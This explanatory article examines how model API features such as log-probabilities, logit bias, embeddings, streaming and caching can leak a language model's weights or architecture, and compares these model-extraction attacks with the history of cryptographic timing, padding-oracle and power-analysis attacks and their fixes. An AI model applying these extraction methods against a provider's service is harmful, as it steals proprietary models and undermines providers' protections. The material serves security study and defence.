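# Which Model API Features Leak a Model's Internals, and What the History of Cryptographic Side Channels Teaches About Restricting Them

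## What a model API returns and what counts as a leak

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which words should follow a given text. Providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. Providers keep the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy could run the model without paying the provider. Providers tend to withhold simpler facts too. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect) out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

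Besides words, an API can return the probabilities of words the model did not pick, a numerical summary of a text, or an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, depending on the settings. The time each response takes to arrive can also be measured. Since 2016, researchers have shown that some of this extra information reveals things the provider meant to hide. Much of that work relies on the last step of a model's computation, which is simple enough to do by hand.

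### How a model produces its next token

A language model's input and output are made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. To produce each new token, the body of the network first turns the whole prompt into an internal vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. In the LLaMA family, the hidden dimension ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, far smaller than the vocabulary.

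The last layer, the output matrix, has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the internal vector gives each token a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the values are all positive and add up to 1. For a prompt *p*, with *g(p)* as the internal vector and **W** as the output matrix, the whole step is

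softmax(**W** · *g(p)*).

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "soup", and a hidden dimension of 1, so its internal vector is a single number. Its output matrix is (2, 1, −1), and the prompt "Would you like a cup of" produces the internal value 0.5.

| Token | Output matrix | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
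| coffee | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| soup | −1 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.12 | −2.10 |

The last column holds the natural logarithm of each probability, which is what APIs usually report. The logarithm undoes the softmax except for one constant, so each log-probability here is the logit minus 1.60, the logarithm of the total 4.97. Because the constant is the same for every token, tea leads coffee by 0.5 in both the logit and log-probability columns. Anyone who sees the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits up to that constant.

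A different prompt changes the internal value but not the matrix. With an internal value of −1, the logits become (−2, −1, 1), and soup becomes the most likely output, with a probability of 0.84. The toy model's logits are always a multiple of (2, 1, −1). A real model's logits are restricted in a similar way, but they can vary in thousands of dimensions instead of one.

The simplest way to choose a token is to always take the most probable one, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that this produces generic and repetitive text. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the system divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more likely, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5,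 the probability of "tea" in the toy model rises from 0.55 to 0.71. The system then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the computation again for the next one.

A customer who receives only text sees one sample from the model's probability distribution. An enormous range of output matrices could produce the answer "tea", but far fewer are consistent with three log-probabilities given to several decimal places. That added precision is a large part of why providers have come to worry about returning log-probabilities, which look like a harmless diagnostic.

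### What customers use the extra features for

Log-probabilities are the most direct of the extras. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with its log-probability (OpenAI, *Create chat completion*). Customers use them to judge how sure a model is of its answer, so that a program can accept confident answers and send doubtful ones to a person. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorting news headlines gave one about a tennis champion's orchestra debut a 97% probability of being "Art" and 1.4% of being "Sports". Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would reveal more, but providers do not return them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, attribute this mainly to size and cost, and perhaps also to a wish to prevent abuse.

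Logit bias is a number the customer sends to the API, between −100 and 100 in OpenAI's interface, which the API adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. In the toy model, a bias of −100 on "tea" leaves coffee with a probability of 0.73 and soup with 0.27. Customers use logit bias to ban an unwanted word or to limit the model to a short list of permitted answers. In an example from an OpenAI help page, banning "pot" in a sentence about making soup might lead the model to write "saucepan" instead. The setting returns no information by itself, but it changes the logits by an amount the customer knows, and that change affects whatever the API does return.

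Embeddings come from a separate endpoint and usually a separate model. The customer sends a text and gets back a list of numbers. The two models that OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* recommends return 1,536 or 3,072 numbers by default. Related texts produce lists that are close together, which lets customers search documents by meaning, group them or recommend similar ones. In research papers, though, "embedding size" often means the hidden dimension of a chat model, which no provider sells.

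The remaining two features concern delivery. With streaming, the API sends the answer while the model is still generating it, so users can start reading before it is finished, as OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains. With caching, the service stores the intermediate results from the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. This helps customers who send the same long instructions thousands of times, because OpenAI responds sooner and charges up to 95% less for the reused part.

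### Leaks in the answer and leaks in its delivery

Log-probabilities and embeddings can leak through their content. The provider sends these numbers deliberately, but an outsider learns something from them that it did not intend to reveal. Studies of such leaks usually treat the API as an oracle, a system that answers an attacker's chosen questions and exposes nothing else. Carlini, Paleka and their co-authors assume what they call a perfect oracle, which rules out any inference from timing or from how the provider built the service.

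A side channel is information that escapes through how a computation runs, such as how long it takes, rather than through its intended result. Streaming and caching both create one. If a service streams each token in its own encrypted packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length despite the encryption. If a service caches prompts, an unusually fast reply may mean that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 120 studies of the security of AI services, distinguishes attackers who can only ask questions from observers who watch timing or network traffic. The observers usually learn about other customers' prompts and answers but little about the model. However, the paper also cites a case in which researchers used response times to work out the type of architecture behind one of OpenAI's embedding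 models.

The two also need different fixes. A provider can stop a leak through a response field by deleting the field. Timing differences come from optimizations that save the provider and its customers money, so hiding them means giving up some of the savings.

In both cases the disclosure counts as a leak because the provider wants secrecy, and customers may have other interests. Finlayson and his co-authors found that log-probabilities can show whether a provider has quietly changed the model behind an API. They would rather providers treated this as a feature than patched it as a bug, because it lets customers check what they are paying for.

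### What an outsider can gain

Most work on these leaks is called model extraction, which means recovering a model's weights, structure or behavior from its answers. Some of these outcomes are much more serious than others.

The most complete is a copy of the weights. Since an outsider cannot open the original to compare, researchers test whether the copy gives the same answers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models *f* and *g* (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs *S* if, for inputs *x* from that set,

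Pr[ |*f(x)* − *g(x)*| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the answers differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of inputs. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a better copy. A copy can match every answer exactly and still have different numbers inside. If we double the toy model's matrix from (2, 1, −1) to (4, 2, −2) and halve every internal value, all the logits stay the same, so no API query could distinguish the two versions. Real models allow the same kind of change on a larger scale, so "exact" recovery of a layer always means exact up to such changes. These changes don't matter to anyone who wants to run the model.

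An outsider may instead learn a fact about the architecture, such as the hidden dimension. That isn't enough to run the model, but a model's width often goes with its total number of weights, so it can help a competitor estimate the model's size and cost. Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker extract the weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, point out that almost all earlier attacks on weights assumed a known architecture, although providers usually hide it and it is valuable in its own right. Zhou and colleagues consider the model's identity worth hiding too. They describe a tool that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight exchanges, which would help an attacker choose a method suited to the model.

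The third gain is a working imitation. The outsider trains another model on many of the original's answers, a process called distillation, aiming for similar performance on some range of tasks rather than identical answers. Log-probabilities can make this training more efficient, but plain text is enough, and text is the product itself. How good the imitation gets is disputed. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and others, which found that imitators pick up a model's style but little of its knowledge or ability, and they conclude that imitation poses a limited threat to the strongest models. The Gudibande study dates from 2023 and used much weaker models, so relying on it now seems unsafe.

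*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) groups the recovery of weights and architecture together, separate from the copying of a model's abilities. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly separates functional imitation from "structural theft". A provider deciding which features to restrict also needs to distinguish architecture from weights, because leaking a model's width is a much smaller loss than leaking its weights.

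Removing a number from the response may close a route to the model's weights or architecture, but a provider that still sells text supplies the material for imitating the model. The defense against imitation therefore has to look at traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) starts from the observation that these attacks need a great many queries, each plausible on its own, so the evidence builds up only over a series of requests.

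### Why the comparison with cryptography is worth making

An encryption algorithm uses a secret key to turn a message into scrambled text. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to keep its key secret even when an attacker can choose messages, see the scrambled versions, and use the results to choose more messages, many times over. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues observed that a customer of a model API is in nearly the same position as this attacker, with the model's weights in place of the key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that survive such attacks, even though that was their main aim. Designers of neural networks aim for accuracy, and the three researchers thought it would be "deeply surprising" if networks turned out to be resistant by accident.

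They also described where the comparison fails. A cipher counts as broken once an attacker can distinguish its output from random noise, even without recovering any of the key, but a model counts as extracted only once the attacker recovers actual weights. Networks compute with rounded decimal numbers, so an attacker must deal with rounding errors that don't arise in a cipher's exact arithmetic. Many different inputs to a network may also produce the same output, which is normal for a classifier but a defect in some cryptographic functions.

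Another difference is that a cipher's output should look like noise, while a model's answer is useful only because it depends on what the weights contain. A provider therefore can't eliminate the leak without making the model useless. The secret is also much larger, which helps the provider. A modern cipher key is a few hundred bits at most, and an attacker who learns it can read everything it protects. The output matrix of the smallest LLaMA model has about 131 million entries, which is only about 2% of the model's seven billion weights.

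The 2020 comparison also assumes an idealized oracle with no timing or other side channels. A real service takes time to respond, as does every computer that runs a cipher, and from 1996 onward cryptographers discovered how much an attacker can learn from that time.

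## 1996 to 2003: timing, error messages and power use reveal cryptographic keys

Until the mid-1990s, most published codebreaking attacked a cipher's mathematics, comparing messages with their encrypted versions to find patterns that revealed the key. Schneier (1998), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, pointed out that a cipher is also a program or a chip, which takes time, draws power and reports errors. Intelligence agencies had exploited such traces for decades, and the US government ran a classified program, TEMPEST, to stop equipment from leaking secrets through electromagnetic emissions. But according to Cipher's *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security* (1995), an item in a newsletter for security researchers, most commercial vendors had dismissed timing leaks as insignificant. Between 1996 and 2003, four published results showed that the vendors were wrong about timing, and that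 error messages and power consumption could leak secrets too.

### Timing the steps of a secret calculation

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods of the period, gives each recipient a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. To decrypt, the recipient's computer treats the encrypted message as a large number *y*, raises *y* to a secret exponent, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*. Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a shared key, uses the same operation.

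The secret exponent has hundreds of binary digits, and in the simplest method the computer works through them one at a time. At each step it squares its running result and, if the digit is 1, also multiplies by *y*. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, the running result starts at 1 and becomes *y*, *y*², *y*³, *y*⁶, *y*¹², *y*¹³, which takes three squarings and three multiplications. The exponents 11 (1011) and 14 (1110) take the same number of each. The total time of one such computation therefore suggests how many digits are 1, but not which ones.

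Kocher's conference paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (August 1996) showed that timing can reveal the whole exponent. His method works because multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that the first digit is 1 and wants the second. The computer multiplies *y*² by *y* only if the second digit is 1. The eavesdropper can see *y*, and so can work out which messages would make that multiplication unusually slow. If those messages also tend to take longer overall, the multiplication probably happened, which means the digit is 1. The eavesdropper can then use the same timings to find each later digit in turn.

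Kocher tested the idea on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit from RSA Laboratories, running on a 120 MHz Pentium computer. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 12. A full calculation with a 256-bit exponent took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235. The variation in one multiplication was thus about a twentieth of the variation in the total. With 250 timings, the method still picked the right guess over a wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. An attacker can go back and correct occasional mistakes, because the predictions stop matching the timings after a wrong guess.

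Longer keys are a weak defense against timing attacks. Each extra binary digit doubles the work of trying every possible exponent, but the number of timings Kocher needed grew only in proportion to the exponent's length.

His figures came from accurate timings of complete calculations on a single computer, and the paper does not describe recovering a key from a live system. Experts disagreed about how dangerous the attack was. Markoff (1995), in *Secure Digital Transactions Just Got a Little Less Secure*, had reported it on the front page of the New York Times eight months before the conference. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, told him the attack was "not easy to mount", and the head of RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software, considered the danger more theoretical than real. Martin Hellman, who helped invent public-key encryption, thought it would pose no threat in probably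 99% of cases but wanted defenses against the rest. Netscape, which made web browsers and servers, paid Kocher a $1,000 bounty and changed its software.

### Why averaging defeats random noise

Markoff mentioned one solution, which was to add random steps to each decryption to hide how long the real calculation took. This hides the timing difference in any single measurement, but an attacker can take many. In *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems*, a January 1996 RSA Laboratories bulletin, Kaliski warned that an attacker could remove noise such as transmission delays by averaging enough measurements.

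Suppose a server answers one kind of message in 50 milliseconds and another in 51, and random delays with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds affect every answer. A single timing says almost nothing about which kind of message the server received. Over many timings, though, some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If σ is the standard deviation of one error, the sum of *n* independent errors has a standard deviation of σ√*n*, because variances (the squares of standard deviations) add up. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average leaves an error of

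σ√*n* / *n* = σ / √*n*.

| Timings averaged | Error of the average with 10 ms of noise | Error of the average with 100 ms of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| 100 | 1 ms | 10 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.1 ms | 1 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 ms | 0.1 ms |

With 10,000 timings of each kind of message, the error is 0.1 milliseconds and the 1-millisecond difference is easy to see. If the server's operator makes the noise ten times larger, the attacker needs a hundred times as many timings, or a million of each kind, to reach the same precision. The extra delay slows answers to both kinds of message equally on average, so the attacker can still measure the difference.

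In Kocher's own, more extreme example, 1,000 timings are enough to break a system whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of 1 second raises the number to (1,000 ms / 10 ms)² × 1,000, or 10 million. To vary that much, the delays would have to average several seconds, which would slow the system for every legitimate user. Kocher conceded that 10 million timings were probably more than most attackers could gather, but that is a small margin in cryptography. DES, a standard cipher of the time, had a 56-bit key and so about 72 quadrillion possible keys.

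The rule assumes that each measurement has independent noise. If a server always added the same delay to the same message, repeating that message would not average the delay away.

### An error message that worked as an oracle

The second result, which required no precise measurement, concerned SSL, the protocol that protected credit card numbers and other private data sent to websites. At the start of an SSL session, the browser chose a random secret from which both sides would derive the session's keys. It put the secret into a standard format called PKCS #1, which begins with two fixed bytes followed by random padding, then encrypted the result with the server's RSA public key and sent it. The server decrypted the message and checked the format. If the format was wrong, some servers sent back an error message specific to that problem.

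A specific error message helps a programmer find out why a connection fails, but anyone who sends the server an encrypted message can also learn one fact about its contents from the error.

Cryptographers already knew that plain RSA was vulnerable to an attacker who could choose encrypted messages and have them decrypted. In the 1998 conference paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, Bleichenbacher explained that people often considered this weakness only theoretical, because the usual analysis assumed a device that returned complete decryptions. He showed that an attack needed only one bit per message, indicating whether the decrypted message was correctly formatted.

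The attack works because RSA lets someone who has recorded another user's encrypted secret alter it so that the hidden number is multiplied by a known factor, without knowing the number itself. The attacker sends many altered versions to the server, which acts as an oracle by revealing whether each one passes the format check. Nearly all fail, but when one passes, its hidden number must begin with the two fixed bytes, which limits the possible values of the original secret. Once only one range of values remains, each further success cuts it roughly in half, until a single value is left.

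In *Recent Results on PKCS #1* (1998), Bleichenbacher, Kaliski and Staddon estimated that between one in 65,000 and one in 260,000 random attempts would pass the check, and that an attack on a 1,024-bit key would typically take about a million messages. Bleichenbacher's tests took between 300,000 and 2 million. He ran them against an oracle he had written himself, but real products had the same weakness. Hal Finney examined three SSL servers and found only one that checked messages properly and did not leak information through its error messages. The SSL documentation did not clearly specify which errors a server should report, so vendors had made their own choices. In its security bulletin *Updates available for the "The Error Message Vulnerability" against secured Internet servers* (1998), Microsoft acknowledged that the problem affected "properly implemented versions of the SSL protocol".

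Each attack exposed only one recorded session and left the server's private key safe, according to CERT/CC (1998), the US center that coordinated responses to security flaws. Microsoft noted that operators might notice the load from a million messages, and that no customer had reported an attack. Bleichenbacher and his co-authors saw little danger for encrypted email, since nobody is likely to process a million messages and consistently reveal which ones failed to decrypt. A web server, by contrast, answers automatically, often without knowing who sent the request.

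The same is true of a model API, and the error-message attack resembles the leaks from log-probabilities more closely than the timing attack does, because error messages and log-probabilities are both information that the service deliberately sends in its normal answer, for a legitimate use. SSL vendors could merge the error messages into one, which would mainly inconvenience programmers looking for a fault. But Bleichenbacher warned that this might not be enough. If a server checks the format first and verifies a digital signature only afterward, it rejects a badly formatted message sooner, and the response time reveals the same bit as the error message.

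### Reading a key from power consumption

A smart card is a plastic card with a chip that holds secret keys, for example to prove that its owner may spend electronic cash. The chip must keep its keys secret even from the person carrying it, because the issuer may not trust its customers. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*) recalled that designers had traditionally assumed that such devices expose only their specified inputs and outputs. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, told Peterson (1998, *Power Cracking of Cash Card Codes*) that extracting a key had previously required "a moderately well-equipped lab".

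In June 1998, Kocher announced in *Differential Power Analysis* that his firm had tested a large number of smart cards and found all of them vulnerable. A 1999 conference paper with the same title, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, describes the firm's method. A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, so its power consumption depends on the instruction it is carrying out and, to a smaller extent, on the data it is handling. Sometimes the pattern is visible to the eye, and Kocher, Jaffe and Jun could pick out the 16 rounds of a DES encryption on a graph of a typical card's power use.

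In the more powerful version, the attacker records the card's power use during many encryptions and then guesses six bits of the key, which have only 64 possible values. For each guess, the attacker predicts whether a particular bit inside the chip was 0 or 1 during each encryption, sorts the recordings into two groups by predicted value, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is effectively random, and the difference shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of recordings. If the guess is right, the groups differ in a bit that the chip actually processed, and a spike remains in the difference at the moment the chip handled that bit.

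Testing the key in pieces takes far fewer guesses than testing whole keys. The last round of DES uses 48 of the key's 56 bits, in eight groups of six. Testing each group separately takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, and finding the remaining eight bits takes at most 256 more. Testing whole keys takes up to 72 quadrillion.

In one of the team's measurements, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the normal variation at that point. If that variation had a standard deviation of 200 microamps, splitting 10,000 recordings into two equal groups would give an error of 200 × √(2 / 5,000) = 4 microamps in the difference between their averages, a tenth of the signal. The team got a clear result from 1,000 recordings and a much cleaner one from 10,000. A refined version of the attack needed fewer than 15 recordings to extract a DES key from most smart cards. Suitable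 sampling equipment cost less than $400, and the team extracted keys from almost 50 products in its laboratory.

The averages show where in the recording a bit matters, so the attacker needs little or no knowledge of how the device works inside. Kocher and his co-authors also reported that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers analyzed the data with crude methods.

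Power analysis requires access to the device, so an attacker cannot use it on a smart card in its owner's wallet or on a remote server. Anyone who can connect to the server, however, can measure its response time.

### Timing a server over a network

In August 2003, seven years after Kocher's paper, *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, by Brumley and Boneh, reported that most people still believed ordinary servers were safe from timing attacks. Servers run many processes at once, which was supposed to mask the time of any one decryption, and Kocher's original method did not work on the faster arithmetic used in common RSA software. Schneier had written in 1998 that timing attacks had already succeeded against commercial servers across the internet, but he gave no details. Brumley and Boneh knew of attacks only on smart cards and similar hardware.

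They chose OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source SSL library. The time taken by two of its shortcuts depended on how the input compared with one of the two secret prime numbers from which the RSA key is built. One shortcut sometimes needed an extra subtraction, and the other switched between a fast and a slow multiplication routine according to the size of the numbers. By timing the server's responses to chosen inputs, an attacker could tell whether the prime was larger or smaller than a guess and gradually narrow down its value. Once the attacker knew half of its digits, an existing mathematical method could recover the rest, and with them the private key.

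The timing differences were about 0.05% of the decryption time. Extracting a 1,024-bit key took about 1.4 million queries and roughly two hours. The attack also worked across three routers on a server in another building about half a mile away. Repeated sampling removed the network's noise, and the researchers concluded that any network with less than a millisecond of variation was vulnerable. They did not test longer internet connections, where, by the averaging rule, greater variation would raise the number of queries needed. This attack revealed the private key, whereas the 1998 attack needed a similar number of queries to expose only one session.

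Brumley and Boneh also found that adding six do-nothing instructions to the program that timed the decryptions reversed the direction of the timing difference for one digit of the secret. A small improvement to OpenSSL's code changed the timing differences too. A developer who tested the software and found no leak therefore could not be sure that the next update would be safe.

Blinding, a defense available since 1996, multiplies each message by a random number before decryption so that the attacker doesn't know which number the computer is processing. OpenSSL 0.9.7 included blinding but left it off by default, and the software that connected OpenSSL to the popular Apache web server did not turn it on. After Brumley and Boneh's work, OpenSSL and several other libraries made blinding the default.

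## 2002 to 2026: which cryptographic countermeasures lasted

By 2003 the makers of cryptographic software knew that timing, error messages and power use could all leak secrets. Over the next two decades they tried several kinds of countermeasure. Some scramble the data being processed so that whatever leaks is useless. Others try to make every operation look the same from outside. The bluntest limit how often anyone can use a key, or remove the leaking feature altogether. Their results are easy to compare because researchers kept retesting the patches for the same flaws.

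### Blinding and masking

Blinding, which OpenSSL made its default in 2003, disguises the number that goes into an RSA decryption. The computer picks a random number *r* and multiplies the encrypted message *y* by *r*^*e*, where *e* is the public exponent. Raising a number to *e* and then to the secret exponent *d* returns the original number, so decrypting the product gives

(*y* · *r*^*e*)^*d* = *y*^*d* · *r* = *m* · *r* (mod *n*),

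where mod *n* means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Dividing by *r* then leaves the message *m*.

A toy key with *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 encrypts the message 4 to 31. If *r* is 2, the computer decrypts 17 instead of 31, gets 8 and divides by 2. If *r* is 5, it decrypts 14, gets 20 and divides by 5. Both calculations give 4, but an eavesdropper who saw only 31 can't tell which number the computer decrypted.

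Blinding requires one random number, *r*, and a few extra multiplications. It has mostly worked, but its weak point is the last step, when the computer divides by *r* to recover the real message. If that division takes a slightly different time for different messages, the timing again leaks information about the message. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, a web page on timing flaws that came to light in 2023, traces leaks in OpenSSL and in NSS, the library behind Firefox, to general arithmetic code with this flaw.

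Masking applies a similar idea to smart cards, where an attacker can record the chip's power use as it handles individual bits. The chip splits each secret bit *b* into random shares. With two shares, it draws a random bit *r* and stores *r* and *b* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. A secret 1 becomes (0, 1) or (1, 0), and a secret 0 becomes (0, 0) or (1, 1), with equal chance in each case. Each share alone is 1 half the time whatever the secret is, so averaging recordings of one share reveals nothing about the secret.

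An attacker must combine measurements of both shares, and the noise in the two measurements compounds. Chari, Jutla and colleagues at IBM proved in 1999 that the number of recordings an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, provided each share's signal is noisy. This is a much better trade-off than adding noise alone, but it requires more computation. With *d* shares, simple operations take about *d* times as much work, and operations that multiply two secret values take about *d*² times as much. The proof also assumes that each share leaks separately, which a chip can violate by handling two shares at the same moment.

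### Making every answer look the same

The easiest way to hide the difference between two errors is to return the same message for both. After Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack exploited SSL's error messages, version 2.1 of the PKCS #1 standard recommended merging the messages into one and checking the format more strictly, as *Public Key Cryptography Standards* (2012) recounts.

Constant-time code addresses the timing differences that, as Bleichenbacher had warned, can remain after the messages are merged. Its sequence of instructions and the memory locations it reads never depend on a secret. If a program compares two codes byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, its running time reveals how many bytes matched. A constant-time version compares every byte, even after it finds a mismatch. The extra computing is usually modest, but the code is hard to write because one ordinary-looking shortcut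 anywhere in it can undo the protection.

A simpler alternative is to hold every answer until a fixed time. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) tested this on a function with an obvious timing difference, and it still leaked. When the researchers added five rounds of random delay, they could no longer tell the two inputs apart. The random delay helped because waiting had already removed most of the difference. Random delay alone does much worse, as the averaging rule implies and as the researchers who broke TLS in 2013 also found.

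### Padding oracles, 2002 to 2026

TLS is the successor to SSL and protects most web traffic. Once the browser and server share a key, they encrypt the traffic with a faster kind of cipher. For many years this was usually a block cipher in CBC mode, which works on blocks of 8 or 16 bytes. Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds filler bytes, called padding, in a fixed pattern. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the pattern and removes the padding.

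In 2002 Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that anyone who can learn whether the padding was correct can decrypt messages without the key. The attack took an average of 1,024 queries per 8-byte block, while Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack, which used the same kind of oracle, took about a million per SSL session.

TLS attached an authentication code to each message, a keyed checksum that exposes tampering. But it computed the code before adding the padding and encrypting everything, so the receiver had to decrypt the message and check the padding before it could detect tampering. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), a blog post on a later attack, says TLS "famously did it the wrong way round".

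Vaudenay showed that several obvious repairs, such as moving the padding to the front or encrypting twice, either failed or were impractical. He at first thought that authenticating the whole padded message was overkill, but changed his mind after the cryptographer David Wagner broke a simpler fix that used a checksum without a key. He then proposed that the sender pad first and then encrypt and authenticate together, so that the receiver rejects a forged message before looking at its padding. Black and Urtubia (2002) made the same case that year in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*. TLS did not require authenticated encryption until 16 years later.

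One reason for the delay is that TLS seemed to have a lucky defense. Any padding error ended the session and destroyed its keys, so an attacker got only one wrong guess per key. Vaudenay called this a bomb oracle and so judged the attack on TLS not so practical. But some programs, such as email clients, automatically reconnect and resend the same password. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues used this to collect evidence about one password over many sessions. They also found that merging the error messages had not been enough, because OpenSSL skipped the authentication check when the padding was wrong and so returned the error faster.

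In response, the TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards told programmers to run the authentication check even when the padding was bad. Bad padding makes it impossible to tell where the message ends, so the standards advised treating the padding as if it had zero length. They acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, but said it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

AlFardan and Paterson proved them wrong in *Lucky Thirteen* in 2013. At certain message lengths, the authentication check did one extra step for some paddings, which changed when the error message arrived. Their basic attack needed about 8.4 million sessions to recover one block, from a machine on the same local network as the server. If the secret was a login cookie that malicious code in the victim's browser could send repeatedly, they estimated about 8,000 sessions per byte. DTLS, a variant of TLS for voice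 calls and games, tolerates errors without ending the session, and the attack on it was fully practical. The limit on key use had made the attack much harder but had not stopped it.

In 2011 Paterson and two co-authors proved that this part of TLS was secure, assuming that an attacker cannot tell why a decryption failed. The proof was correct, but real software did not satisfy the assumption. In 2012 another team noticed essentially the same timing difference and dismissed it as "too small to be measured over the network".

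The flaw was hard to repair. AlFardan and Paterson wrote a version of the decryption procedure that did the same amount of authentication work for every message, and tested it on OpenSSL. The timing gap shrank from about 2.5 microseconds to 0.32. By the averaging rule, this nearly eightfold reduction means an attacker needs about 60 times as many timings. In their test, telling two messages apart took one session before the change and 128 sessions after it, with slightly lower reliability. They also tried adding random delays, which were "surprisingly ineffective". OpenSSL's own patch, which aimed to close the gap completely, took around 500 lines of new code.

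Meanwhile, various padding flaws kept appearing in commercial products. *Revisiting and Evaluating Software Side-channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in Cryptographic Applications* (2019) lists cases from Microsoft's web server in 2010 to a Citrix gateway in 2019, with IBM, Huawei and Intel products in between.

Many of these involved Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA, which had a similar history. After 1998, the designers of TLS kept the vulnerable RSA format and added a countermeasure. If a decrypted message had the wrong format, the server should continue with a random secret, so that the connection failed later in the ordinary way. *Stacco* (2017) describes how some servers generated the random secret only when the format was wrong, and the extra time this took became a new oracle. TLS 1.2 gave longer instructions to cover such cases.

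In 2017 *The ROBOT Attack*, by Böck, Somorovsky and Young, reported the 19-year-old flaw on servers belonging to 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook and PayPal. To prove it, the researchers signed a message with Facebook's private key. Products from at least seven vendors were vulnerable. The researchers acknowledged that little in their attack was new. The 1998 attack used error messages, and they added timeouts, dropped connections and duplicated messages as signals and tried a shortened exchange with the server. The vendors had merged the error messages but left these other differences in place.

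ROBOT left out timing attacks, which it considered very hard to exploit in practice. Hubert Kario of Red Hat, a software company, tested them and published the results in 2023 under the name Marvin. Red Hat's page lists more than 30 affected pieces of software, including OpenSSL, Java, Node.js and the Linux kernel. Two widely used Python libraries had issued fixes for the same weakness in 2020, and Red Hat marks both fixes as "verified ineffective". Decrypting a message took a couple of hours on an ordinary laptop against these libraries, and a few days against a vulnerable OpenSSL server in the worst case, with the attacker on the same network switch. GnuTLS, another library, needed a second fix because the first was incomplete. One of its leaks came from code that decided which error to print when debugging was switched on.

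Even repairs that work may cover only part of the problem. Red Hat notes that most applications built on OpenSSL received workarounds, but that applications using separate security hardware may still be vulnerable. Java received fixes for the Marvin attack in January 2024 and April 2025.

### Taking the feature away

One library on Red Hat's list, rustls, was safe because it had never supported RSA key exchange, in which the browser sends a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. In August 2018 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published TLS 1.3, which dropped RSA key exchange and CBC mode. It allowed only ciphers that encrypt and authenticate in one operation, as Vaudenay had advised. Red Hat ranks Bleichenbacher-type attacks first among the reasons for removing RSA key exchange.

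Removing key exchange methods from TLS 1.3 improved performance. Sullivan explains in *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* that with fewer methods to choose from, a browser can guess which one the server will accept and send its half of the key exchange immediately. Setting up a connection then takes one round trip instead of two, which saves up to 200 milliseconds on a slow mobile network.

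Dropping RSA key exchange was hardest on people with old equipment. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told Böck and colleagues that about 1% of its connections still used it. Most of those users only needed a newer browser. But Cisco's ACE devices supported no other key exchange, and Cisco had stopped making them and would not issue an update, so their owners had to stay vulnerable or buy a replacement. Böck and colleagues reported that Cisco's own website was apparently running on these devices.

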